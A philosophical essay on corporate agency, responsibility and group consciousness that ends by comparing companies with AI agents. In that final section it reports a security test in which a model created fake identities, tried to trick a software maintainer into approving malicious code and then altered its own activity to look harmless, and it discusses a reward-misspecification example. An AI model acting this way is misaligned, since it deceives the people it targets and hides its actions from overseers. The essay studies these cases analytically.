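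Each person's share of responsibility is difficult to work out. Suppose nine directors vote seven to two for a dangerous policy. None of the seven made a difference, because the policy would still have passed if any one of them had voted against it. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for a decision that most of the board wanted. Under a better test, which List takes from the law of causation, a person contributes to a result if their act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce it. Five votes are enough to pass the policy, and each of the seven directors belongs to a group of five that would fall short without that director's vote, so all seven contributed.

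That test works less well for the employees whose votes on the premises lost them a pay rise they all wanted to keep. List infers that no general scheme can always divide a group's responsibility among its members. An individualist may reply that any employee had some control over the result if they could foresee it and could have prevented it by voting differently.

### Three reasons to blame only people

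The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. On his view, a guilty agent must have formed an intention and carried it out by moving its own body. The chief officer did both when he walked off the car deck. The company has no body, so it cannot act directly, and anything it is said to do is done by people.

People can be guilty of acts that others perform, for example when someone hires a killer. Velasquez can answer that the client at least used his own body to speak or pay. But a paralysed man might steer a machine by signals from an implant in his brain. If he drives it at someone on purpose, he is guilty, although he hasn't moved. His guilt apparently rests on his direct control of the machine. A company controls its staff less directly, because a sailor, unlike a machine, can refuse an order. That is a reason to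 blame the sailor for obeying a wicked order, but it doesn't obviously excuse the company that gave it.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raised a different doubt in a 2019 article, which List describes as arguing against the moral responsibility of both robots and collective agents. They rely on Alfred Mele's theory that an agent's history affects whether its values are its own. In Mele's example, Ann became a devoted philosopher through years of her own choices. Her easygoing colleague Beth wakes up with exactly Ann's values because someone brainwashed her overnight. Beth isn't autonomous when she acts on these values, because they bypassed her own judgment. An organisation is in some ways like Beth, since its founders give it its goals and a new owner can quickly replace those goals.

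This objection is strongest against a young company, or a subsidiary that takes its targets from a parent company. An old university has revised its aims many times through its own procedures in light of what it had learned, which looks more like Ann's history. Its founders designed the first of those procedures, but adults aren't blameless just because parents and teachers shaped their first habits of thought. The harder question is whether the organisation's procedures allow it to reject the goals it started with. Many companies' procedures allow only the owners to do this.

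A third worry is that a company has no moral understanding apart from that of its members. If a safety committee decides that a practice is unacceptable, the members are the ones who understand why, and a committee of people with no moral sense would be no use however good its rules were. This is true, and it makes a company unlike a brain, to which it is often compared, because neurons don't understand anything on their own. But how a company is organised determines whether its members' understanding affects what it does, so its response to moral reasons can differ sharply from theirs. The captains who asked for warning lights saw the danger and said so, and the company did nothing until people had died. If the same captains had worked under a rule that any safety request had to go before the board, the company might have acted.

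### Can a company feel guilty?

Some philosophers think that full moral agency also requires emotions such as guilt and indignation. Someone who knows that others call lying wrong, but never minds having lied, seems to lack something we appeal to when we blame people. Employees can feel guilty about what their company did, but that guilt is their own rather than the company's.

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued that a company could have states that play the same role in moral agency as guilt. A guilty person believes that she did wrong, finds it hard to put the matter aside, and wants to make amends and do better. A company might record in its own deliberations that it wronged people, keep the case on the board's agenda, compensate the victims and change its procedures. It could have an equivalent of indignation if it objected to a supplier's mistreatment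 of workers and pressed the supplier to answer for it. Björnsson and Hess claimed only that if companies really have beliefs and aims of their own, some of them can have these states too.

Their argument doesn't show that any such state feels like anything, and whether guilt without feeling is still guilt depends on one's view of consciousness. There is also a practical difficulty, which they acknowledge in their title. A company that expects a lawsuit has good commercial reasons to apologise, pay and reform, so outsiders can't easily tell corporate guilt from public relations. The best evidence of corporate guilt would be a company that kept paying compensation for an old wrong after the press and the courts had lost interest.

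### Punishing something with no body

A company could be fit to bear responsibility even if holding it responsible achieved little. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) treats these as separate issues. It finds support in the philosophy of mind for List and Pettit's view that group agents are fit for legal responsibilities, but raises objections to their view of what we gain by assigning those responsibilities.

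A company can't go to prison, but the main difficulty with fining it, as the American lawyer John Coffee set out in a 1981 article, is that other people bear the cost. Shareholders lose part of their investment, even if they bought their shares after the crime. Workers may lose their jobs and customers may pay more, while the manager who broke the law may have moved to another firm.

A fine can't always be large enough to deter a company. Suppose a company worth $10 million can make $1 million from a crime, and the authorities have an 8% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million for the crime to lose money on average, and the company doesn't have that much. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. He suggested that a convicted company should sometimes pay in new shares, which would go to a fund for victims of crime. If a company with nine million shares issues another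 million to the fund, it keeps its cash, which protects workers and customers, but every existing holding loses a tenth of its value, including those of innocent shareholders.

Prosecuting managers as well avoids this problem but brings back the one in the Herald case, where no single person's fault matched the harm. It may also tempt a company to shift the blame onto a junior employee. List suggests restricting or withdrawing a company's permission to operate, as the corporate equivalent of taking away a person's liberty. That stops the dangerous activity, but closing a ferry line also puts its stewards out of work.

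Parliament eventually changed the law under which the Herald and Southall prosecutions had failed. The Law Commission's *Involuntary Manslaughter* (1996) had proposed an offence based on failures of management, and the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 created one. A jury can now convict an organisation if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, provided senior management played a substantial part in the failure. No individual has to be guilty of manslaughter. A judge can fine the organisation and also order it to correct the fault and publicise its conviction.

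The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical, had only eight employees. A pit had collapsed on a young geologist in 2008. The company was fined £385,000, more than a year's turnover, and the trial judge accepted that this might put it out of business. A firm that small could have been prosecuted under the old law too, so the case provided little evidence of how the Act would work against a large one.

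### Decisions that nobody answers for

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British writer Dan Davies described what he calls accountability sinks. An airline cancels a flight and a passenger complains at the desk. The rules forbid the clerk from putting her on another airline, and the people who wrote them have probably never heard of her case. Blaming the clerk would be unfair and wouldn't change anything. Davies's principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

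One of his examples comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. In 1999 the Dutch airline KLM received 440 ground squirrels from Beijing without the right papers. The agriculture ministry ordered KLM to destroy them if it couldn't send them back, and staff put them through a shredder. KLM said afterwards that its staff had followed the rules but the order had been unethical.

An accountability sink can exist without a responsibility gap. The directors who approved the airline's policy may be entirely to blame for how the passenger was treated, but she has no way to make them answer for it. Not all sinks are deliberate or harmful. An examiner who has to follow a fixed marking scheme can't give in to a pleading parent, which is partly the purpose of the scheme. A sink does harm when nobody can make an exception and complaints never reach anyone who could change the rule. The organisation then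 lacks information it needs to judge its own conduct, and having that information was one of the conditions for being fit to blame.

The captains' requests for a warning light reached people who could have acted on them, so the managers who refused can't claim that a sink kept them from knowing. The standing order on the Herald was closer to a sink, because it treated silence as a report that all was well. Nobody had to tell the captain that the doors were shut, so there was nobody whose word he could have questioned.

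## Can a company or a state be conscious?

A company could compensate its victims and change its procedures without feeling anything. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Presumably a bat is conscious in this sense and a table is not. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) attacked functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, by asking whether a billion people working together could have experiences as a group.

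Block mainly attacked a version of functionalism that describes minds the way engineers describe simple machines. His example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two states. In the first state, a dime gets you a Coke, and a nickel only moves the machine to the second state. In the second, a nickel gets you a Coke, a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These rules completely define the two states, whatever the machine is made of. According to this version of functionalism, a person has a similar but vastly longer table of rules, and being in pain is just being in one of the states it defines.

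Suppose a table of rules specifies how you would respond to any input in any state, and the government of China agrees to run it for an hour to control an artificial body that looks like yours. Each of a billion citizens gets a radio and one rule to follow, and satellites display a letter that everyone can see, which stands for the current state. For example, when the letter is G and a certain signal arrives from the body, one citizen sends a particular signal back and changes the letter to M. If everyone follows their rule, the body reacts to everything as you would.

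When the letter in the sky is the one for pain, the theory implies that the whole system is in pain. Block doubts that the system feels anything. If it doesn't, pain can't be the same thing as a state in the table. The argument is about what pain is and doesn't directly concern the actual Chinese state, which nobody has organised to imitate a person.

One objection is that a billion people with radios would react far too slowly. Block replies that we wouldn't deny that intelligent beings have minds just because we could follow their conversations only on time-lapse film. Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that a billion people were far too few. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they put the minimum at a one followed by 30 million zeros, a crowd too large for anyone to have reliable intuitions about. Numbers like this arise because a table needs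 rules for every possible state, and 100 million on-off switches have about that many combinations.

Block admits that grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. But we know that brains can have feelings because we have both, and we don't know this about crowds. He adds that the artificial body's screams are poor evidence of pain, because the designers built the system to imitate your screams. This second point doesn't apply to companies and states.

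### Do people think companies have feelings?

Block's argument relies on an intuition he expects his readers to share. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested people's intuitions about companies by asking them to rate sentences about a firm called Acme Corp. from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences in which Acme decided, wanted, intended, believed or knew something each averaged above 5. Those in which it experienced great joy, got depressed or felt excruciating pain averaged below 4, with pain at about 2. In another test, "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored about 5, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored about 2. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute thoughts to groups but resist attributing feelings to them.

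Later researchers disputed this. Only the first of the two sentences about being upset mentions what Acme is upset about, so they differ in more than the word "feeling". Adam Arico reported in 2010 that sentences about a company's feelings sound more natural with this kind of context. Arico, Mark Phelan and Shaun Nichols then argued in 2013 that people who accept such sentences are often thinking of the company's members. If so, the ratings don't even show that people ascribe beliefs to the company itself. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared people in the United States and Hong Kong and concluded that the intuition against group experience is "to some extent, culturally specific rather than universally held" (quoted in List 2018, *What is it like to be a group agent?*).

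Even if everyone gave the same answers, these studies would mainly show how people talk. People also say that markets are nervous, though few of them would expect a market to feel nervous.

### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, gives little weight to the intuition that a conscious state is absurd, since much of modern physics also sounds absurd. He addresses materialists, who hold that people are conscious because the matter in their bodies is organised in the right way. He thinks most of them already accept premises that imply the United States is probably conscious, in addition to its citizens.

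He first tries to weaken our prejudice in favour of beings that come in one piece, using two imaginary species:

- Supersquids are as clever as people, and their brains are spread over a thousand tentacles linked by light signals. They can detach their tentacles and send them across the sea without interrupting their thoughts, because the signals pass through the water.
- Antheads look like woolly mammoths, learn English, enjoy Shakespeare and get elected to office. Their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect has any idea who Shakespeare was.

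A materialist who met these creatures would probably accept that they were conscious, because it would be narrow-minded to insist on a body like ours. If so, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the parts can be animals. It doesn't have to be very clever either, since most materialists think that rabbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel asks what a country lacks that a rabbit or an anthead has.

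Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has plenty of communication between its parts. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. The United States has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in the eye. If one in 300 of these cells is responding to something that other people have made or done, that also comes to 100 trillion connections.

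He also argues that the country uses information to pursue goals. Its army goes around mountains, its agencies watch for asteroids, and after the attacks of September 2001 it responded in many ways at once. It keeps track of itself through the census and tells other countries its position through the State Department. Its long history of dealing with its surroundings helps give its statements meaning.

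The comparison of connections is weaker than it sounds, because by this measure someone looking at an old wall receives information from the bricklayer. Schwitzgebel admits that hardly any of what reaches the eye gets past attention, but says the same is true of signals between neurons. He also points out that a mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, so consciousness may require far less communication than a human brain has.

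### Rejecting a premise

Schwitzgebel considers three ways for a materialist to avoid his conclusion. One is to say that nobody is conscious, because the concept is as confused as that of demonic possession. Another is to say that consciousness is rare, for example because it requires language. But this excludes dogs and babies, and it might not exclude the United States, which issues statements. The third is to require neurons. But if human-like aliens turned out to have something else in their heads, it would be hard to say why that should rule out consciousness. Block and John Searle avoid this problem by requiring only something similar to human biology in the relevant ways, but they don't specify which ways are relevant.

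A materialist could instead claim that no conscious being can contain other conscious beings. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing able to feel pain can be made of parts that could each feel pain, to rule out swarms of bees. Block offered a counterexample by imagining a region of space where tiny people fly ships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. If you moved there, after a few years of eating and breathing you would consist mostly of these ships, but your brain would work as before and you would presumably still feel pain.

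François Kammerer defended a more refined rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule was ad hoc, might not exclude all existing groups, and made a group's consciousness depend on odd details of what goes on inside its members.

Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations, like a thermometer's, depend on what conscious people mean by them, and that using a column of mercury as a thermometer doesn't make it conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that we read a thermometer from outside, whereas citizens are parts of their country, as insects are parts of an "anthead", his imagined animal with insects in place of neurons. This reply weakens the objection but gives no positive reason to think that the country feels anything.

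### No central witness

Nobody on the Palau's bridge was aware of everything happening there, and no official in Washington knows everything the government knows. This might seem another reason to think a country can't be conscious, but in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that no part of a human brain takes in the whole either.

Part of Dennett's evidence was an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau, who flashed a spot of one colour and, a moment later, a spot of another colour beside it. If the first spot is red and the second is green, people see a single spot that moves and turns green about halfway across. Yet the brain gets no information about the green spot until the second flash. It may delay the experience until it has edited it, or rewrite the memory afterwards. Dennett thought there was no fact about which of these happens, because there is no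 place in the brain where a finished picture appears to a viewer. In his view, many processes interpret the flashes at the same time, and an interpretation counts as conscious if it gains enough influence over memory, speech and action. He later compared this influence to fame.

If Dennett is right that the brain has no inner witness, the lack of one doesn't distinguish countries from people. Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness may depend on groups of neurons firing within milliseconds of each other, which people in an office can't match. But neurons also fire in step during some seizures in which the patient loses consciousness, so precise timing can't be enough. Schwitzgebel doubts that it is even necessary. He imagines planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours to arrive, and he sees no good reason to call them unconscious.

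David Chalmers suggested a better reason to doubt that a country is conscious, though he didn't endorse it. On this view, a country's intelligence comes mostly from individual people, and only to a small extent from the connections between them. Suppose a mammoth were steered by two little people who sit in its hump and talk. The mammoth might behave cleverly, but we would hardly think it had experiences of its own in addition to theirs.

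Schwitzgebel replies that the parts of a rabbit's brain also do much of its work. For example, one subsystem detects a snake and passes the result to the rest. But a citizen who leaves the country can still see, talk and plan, while a piece of a rabbit's visual system can do very little alone. This difference seems real, but someone still has to explain why consciousness should depend on it.

Dennett told Schwitzgebel that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than plainly false, because its behaviour and organisation are so unlike ours. Schwitzgebel partly agrees. He says that if the country is angry, no blood rushes to its head, and he doesn't claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like to a country.

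### Do organisations integrate enough information?

List begins his argument against group experience by distinguishing experience from awareness. On his account, the FBI is aware of a fact if it holds an explicit belief about it that it can use and report. In his example, a university in effect falls asleep during the holidays, and a scandal in the press can wake it. He has no doubt that groups can be conscious in this sense. Pettit also endorsed some form of group consciousness in 2018, but Schwitzgebel, in the blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), found it unclear how far Pettit meant experience.

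To find out whether a group has experiences, we need a principle that connects how a system works with whether it feels anything, and List reviews several such principles.

| What consciousness might require | Could a company have it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Being an agent | yes | it may include thermostats |
| Thoughts about one's own thoughts | yes, with the right procedures | it seems to exclude many animals |
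| A living brain | no | it doesn't explain what is special about brains |
| A "workspace" that collects information and shares it widely | yes | it may account only for awareness |
| Highly integrated information | probably not | the theory behind it is disputed |

List relies on the last of these, which comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another too much to be separated into nearly independent halves.

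In the simplified version of the theory that List uses, a system's integration is the amount of information that crosses between its parts where the connection is weakest, allowing for the size of the parts. For example, four lights might form a ring in which, every second, each light copies the one on its left. If the ring is divided into two pairs of neighbours and one pair is set at random, one light in the other pair becomes unpredictable, which amounts to one bit of information. The same is true in the other direction, so two bits cross the divide. The ring's integration is two bits. If the lights are rewired as two separate pairs, in which each light copies only its partner, no information crosses between the pairs and the integration is zero.

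Some evidence from the brain fits the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but apparently doesn't produce consciousness, and its parts seem much less integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the activity spreads in a complex pattern if the person is awake, but stays local or becomes uniform if the person has lost consciousness.

List gives three reasons to think that a company or state has very little integration:

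- Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, such as a firm's divisions, so they are easy to divide.
- Even a central body, such as a board of directors, would still function to some extent if the behaviour of some members became random.
- Most of the information processing takes place inside individual people.

The second reason is the weakest, because the important factor is how much the other directors' behaviour depends on the random ones, and people can respond to random messages in an orderly way. Each light in the ring follows its rule perfectly, yet it depends entirely on its neighbour. The first and third reasons are stronger, but List doesn't calculate a figure for any organisation, which would be extremely difficult. He expects it to be far lower than the figure for a mouse's brain.

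Under integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, conscious systems cannot overlap. If one system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious. According to the theory, the cortex is conscious and the whole brain is not, because the cortex is more integrated. By the same rule, a company would not be conscious as long as each of its employees is more integrated than the company is.

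Schwitzgebel thinks this rule has an absurd consequence. If an enormous election made a country slightly less integrated than one voter's brain, one more postal ballot could make the country more integrated than that brain, and every voter would lose consciousness without behaving any differently. He also finds it odd that Tononi attributes a tiny bit of consciousness to a photodiode but is reluctant to accept group consciousness.

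List's case requires high integration to be necessary for consciousness, but not sufficient. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible number-crunching system with very high integration but no sign of intelligence, which counts against sufficiency and so doesn't affect List's case. The case doesn't require the exclusion postulate either.

If consciousness doesn't require integrated information, List's argument fails, and a company with good internal communication might qualify as conscious under the workspace theory. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and experiments published in 2025 challenged important predictions of both theories. Even if integrated information theory is correct, it doesn't rule out group experience in principle. *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls List's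 rejection "too quick", because a group could be organised to integrate enough information, though its experiences would probably be very different from ours. List agrees that a science-fiction group might manage this, so he and the paper differ mainly in emphasis.

### What we might owe a company

List uses his conclusion to defend a view he and Pettit had published earlier, that an oil company should answer for its spills but should not have all the rights of a person. Critics asked how they could justify this difference if they defined agency the same way for people and groups. List now suggests that only a being that can have experiences matters for its own sake, so a company's rights would have to serve people or other conscious beings. Its right to make contracts easily passes this test, but he thinks an unrestricted right to pay for political speech may not.

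List's defence needs an argument that experience matters more than the capacity for moral judgment, as well as the claim that companies feel nothing. Someone could hold that any agent capable of moral judgment deserves respect, whether or not it has feelings. A well-organised company might then deserve some respect for its own sake.

Schwitzgebel doesn't know whether Exxon-Mobil would be conscious if the United States were, or whether it would then have rights, and he worries about the moral implications. Even if we were sure that a company had experiences, we would not know what was good for it. We can recognise a rabbit's pain because its behaviour and nervous system are similar to ours, but nobody can say whether a merger would hurt a company, or whether bankruptcy would be worse for it than a slow decline. Its lawyers, managers and staff may fight to keep it open, but this is little evidence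 that closing would be bad for the company itself, because the lawyers are paid to fight and the others have jobs to lose.

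## What do companies and markets show about AI agents?

If a company can be an agent without feeling anything, perhaps a computer program can too. People who write about artificial intelligence often compare it with older institutions. Some compare AI systems with companies and infer that the systems can be agents, while others compare them with markets and government offices and infer that they aren't.

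### AI that runs on people

List thinks a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of circuits. The logician Rohit Parikh had used the term "social software" for procedures such as voting systems, which people carry out much as a computer carries out a program. List extends the idea to whole organisations. If a firm is an agent because its records represent the world, its budget sets goals and its staff act on both, then a machine that does these things with electronic states is also an agent.

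List also compares the tests that people use for companies and for AI systems. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. List expects that anything that does well in a suitable version of this test can also be predicted from Dennett's intentional stance, and vice versa.

Passing either test is weaker evidence of agency for a language model than for a company. Developers train language models on text written by people, so a model may sound like an agent even if nothing inside it works like a belief or a goal. Block made a similar point about his artificial body's screams.

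It therefore helps to examine the internal states of AI systems. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that an accurate picture of the world may help a system predict text, so training that rewards only good predictions could still produce states that work like beliefs. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found some support for this in language models, where individual units encoded the positions of places or the dates of events. The models' representations of space and time held up when the researchers reworded the prompts. This is evidence that the models represent the world, which is the first of List's conditions, but it doesn't show that they have goals.

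### Models as a new kind of market

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that the debate about whether large models are agents is a mistake. They start from the fact that large societies need summaries. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, as Hayek explained, and an election result condenses millions of opinions. These summaries leave out a great deal, but they let strangers coordinate.

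On this view, a large model is a summary of a vast amount of human writing and pictures, and people can rearrange what it contains. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The somebody she may feel she is talking to is an imaginary character, of the kind people have always used to pass on information. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as a new form of information retrieval rather than minds.

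Farrell and colleagues reserve "agent" for something that can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They count people and other animals as agents and accept that a machine might one day become one, but they deny that making large models larger will produce such a machine.

Farrell and Shalizi's comparison is useful because it draws attention to who gains from a summary. *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Nineteenth-century Chicago created a national grain market by sorting grain into a few grades, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade. They kept the difference in price, and the farmers who had sold them the grain struggled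 to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them. An employer who uses a model to sort job applicants also relies on rough categories, and people who learn where the boundaries lie can exploit them whether or not the model is an agent.

### The agents of 2026

Farrell and colleagues write mostly about the model itself, but an AI agent also includes software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it a task, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent reads the code, changes a line, runs the test, reads the error message and tries a different change. It meets List's three conditions at least as well as Pettit's robot with its bottles, because the request gives it a goal, it updates its picture of the program from the files and error messages, and it edits the program.

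An agent can act on representations that a large model supplies, even if the model is only a summary of other people's writing, just as Hewlett-Packard's managers could use the price in an internal market to plan. Farrell and colleagues may therefore be right about the model but wrong about a system that contains it.

Stronger evidence comes from how AI agents respond to obstacles. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a report on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. During a cybersecurity test, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Unlike Pettit's sunflower, this system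 tried several ways of reaching a goal its testers had set. Fourie calls the case anecdotal, and it doesn't show how reliably such systems behave this way.

There are several objections to this conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that training a language model to minimise errors doesn't make the finished model an optimiser. It cites research by Hägele and colleagues (2026) in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. If an agent loses track of its task after an hour, it is reasonable to doubt that it has a lasting goal, but it may still have had a goal for the first ten minutes. Another objection is that many systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List replies that a hibernating animal is still an agent when awake, and that a drone could watch a coastline for months after a single instruction.

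A requirement that agents design their own goals would be harder to meet. The agent in the security test apparently chose intermediate goals, such as winning a maintainer's trust, but not its final one. By that standard, though, a subsidiary that takes its targets from a parent company isn't an agent either. Fourie also mentions a stricter account, which requires an agent to maintain its own boundaries, as a living thing does, and to take its standards from what it needs to survive. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros used that account to argue that language models aren't agents. It would also exclude Pettit's robot, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "agent".

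Calling something a social technology doesn't settle whether it is an agent. A company is a means of coordinating people, and List thinks it is an agent too. Farrell and Shalizi can avoid this objection because they deny that bureaucracies have intentions, but their argument about AI then depends on their being right in the older debate about whether organisations have intentions.

### Agency without one mind, or without consciousness

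If List is right that some organisations are agents, then an agent doesn't need a single mind that surveys everything it does, because nobody inside these organisations does that. Few people deny this last point, but Ludwig and Spiegel deny that organisations are agents, since they think only the members act.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the whole needs no mind. People with minds still handle each part of a company's work, so companies don't show that one can build an agent with no minds anywhere in it. The conclusion does remove one objection to AI agents, which is that a language model can sound like a different person in each conversation. A company's staff also speak in many voices, but the company can still act as a single agent because it has procedures that settle which voices it acts on. An AI agent needs something that does the same job, such as a stored plan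 that it follows and updates.

Companies might also show that agency doesn't need consciousness, if they are agents and aren't conscious. This argument is weaker, because List's case that companies feel nothing relies partly on a disputed theory of consciousness, and a critic may deny that anything without experiences is really an agent. Fourie reports that Velasquez took this second view in his later work, holding that only a conscious mind literally contains intentions. On his account, a group has only "as if" intentions, either by analogy with people or because somebody, such as a lawmaker, has decided to treat the group as if it had them.

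List defines agency without mentioning experience, so he doesn't depend on the example of companies. In his paper on free will, he defines that more demanding notion without mentioning experience either. On his definition, a system has free will if it is an agent, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does. Control means that its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. For example, a man's intention to vote yes controls whether he raises his arm if he wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

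A computer program seems to fail the condition about alternatives, because the exact state of its circuits may determine its next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. If we describe a self-driving car only by what it detects and what it aims for, many different states of its circuits fit that description. Some may lead it to brake and others to swerve, so both are possible at that level. A sceptic will say this shows only that we don't know the exact state of the circuits, not that the car has a choice. List would answer that we describe people in the same way, and that we can't explain what they do by listing the states of their neurons.

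He doesn't attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess program, because we can explain either just as well without mentioning choice. He also doesn't claim to have settled whether any existing AI system has free will. He thinks companies can meet the same three conditions, and that a company or a machine is responsible for its choices only if it can also make moral judgments.

### People make up companies, but they only make AI systems

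List identifies an important difference between companies and AI systems. A company is made up of people, whereas people usually only cause an AI system to exist and to behave as it does. If everyone who works for an airline stopped working, the airline could do only what its machines did for it. An AI agent started on a Friday evening may go on working all weekend, even while its designers, owner and operator are asleep.

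This makes it easier to argue that an AI system is a separate agent. List and Pettit needed the discursive dilemma to answer critics who say that a company is nothing more than its members, but no such argument is needed for a machine whose states don't consist of anybody's opinions.

The people whose writing went into a language model helped to cause it, but they are not parts of it in the way that directors are parts of a company. Farrell and colleagues might object that the model does consist of these people's opinions, but it would give the same answers tomorrow even if they all changed their minds tonight. A company could have a new policy the day after its whole board changed its mind.

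The difference also affects whom we can blame. List assigns responsibility for an AI system to the people who operate it, authorise its use or design it, the same kinds of role that carry responsibility in a company. In the Herald case, the inquiry could blame a sailor for being asleep because closing the doors was his job. When an AI agent does harm by itself over a weekend, no one may have had the job of taking the step that caused it. More of the responsibility then falls on the people who designed the system or allowed it to run unattended.

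### Will the rules for companies work?

Governments have centuries of experience in restraining powerful organisations. Many of their methods work on companies because companies are made of people who want money and fear prison. A fine gives a manager a reason to change a policy, but it gives no such reason to an AI agent that owns nothing. So even if companies and AI agents both have goals, these methods may not work on AI.

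Some rules should carry over even if a machine doesn't care about punishment, because they act on the people around it. List suggests strict liability where a system can't be a responsible agent, so that its owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was careless. He also supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

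Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company is a collective, legal, non-human agent, a combination he calls conventional. He treats an AI system as an individual non-human agent, which he calls controversial whether its agency is legal or moral. He argues that an AI system's actions might have legal consequences even if it falls far short of moral agency. The scheme records which combinations people already accept, but it doesn't show that rules designed for one will work for another.

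The best argument for borrowing from company governance comes from the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), they compared the goals designers give machines with the contracts employers give workers. No contract can cover everything that might happen, because the parties can't foresee it all, writing it down is expensive, and courts can't check some of what matters. A worker who follows the written terms too literally may do something his employer never wanted. Designers have the same difficulty when they specify a machine's goal.

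"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room where a vase stands in the way. Suppose the straight path takes one minute per box and the path around the vase takes a minute and a half. In an eight-hour day, the robot can move 480 boxes if it knocks the vase over on its first trip, or 320 if it goes around. If the reward is one point per box and doesn't account for the vase, the robot earns more by breaking it. The designer could prevent this by subtracting more than 160 points for a broken vase, but only if she had thought of the vase, and she would also have to anticipate other obstacles, such as a cat.

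A human worker paid by the box faces the same incentive but will normally walk around the vase. He knows that his employer, his colleagues and, if necessary, a court would treat breaking it as a breach of his duties, because law and custom fill in what his contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should build machines that can work out what a community would read into an incomplete instruction, instead of trying to write complete instructions.

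Economists have also studied what to do when gaps remain. If a school pays teachers only for test results, they may neglect what the tests don't measure, so it can be better to reward measurable work less strongly. A loan agreement may pass control of a business to the lender when the borrower misses a payment. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would transfer a decision to a person in certain situations.

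These methods have limits, because a system that knows what people would object to won't necessarily act on that knowledge. A language model can easily tell a user that a robot shouldn't break vases. When Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity to look harmless, it apparently had some representation of what an observer would find suspicious, and used it to hide what it had done. The worker who goes around the vase also wants to keep his job and his friends, and he had these motives before he signed anything. A machine's motives come from the same training that was supposed to teach it the rules, so if the training goes wrong, there may be nothing else to restrain it.

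### Are companies already superintelligent?

Several writers have argued that dangerous artificial agents arrived long before computers. In a December 2017 talk, the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross described companies as old, slow AIs that pursue profit. The same month, Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism", a line quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argued that people gave much of their power to artificial agents when they created modern states and companies.

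The comparison combines the claims that companies are agents, that they are more capable than people, and that their goals conflict with ours. The second claim is true only for some tasks. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* contrasts aircraft design with Go. Thousands of engineers can work on different parts of an airliner at once and together produce something far better than any of them could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than find its best player, who would not have beaten the world champion.

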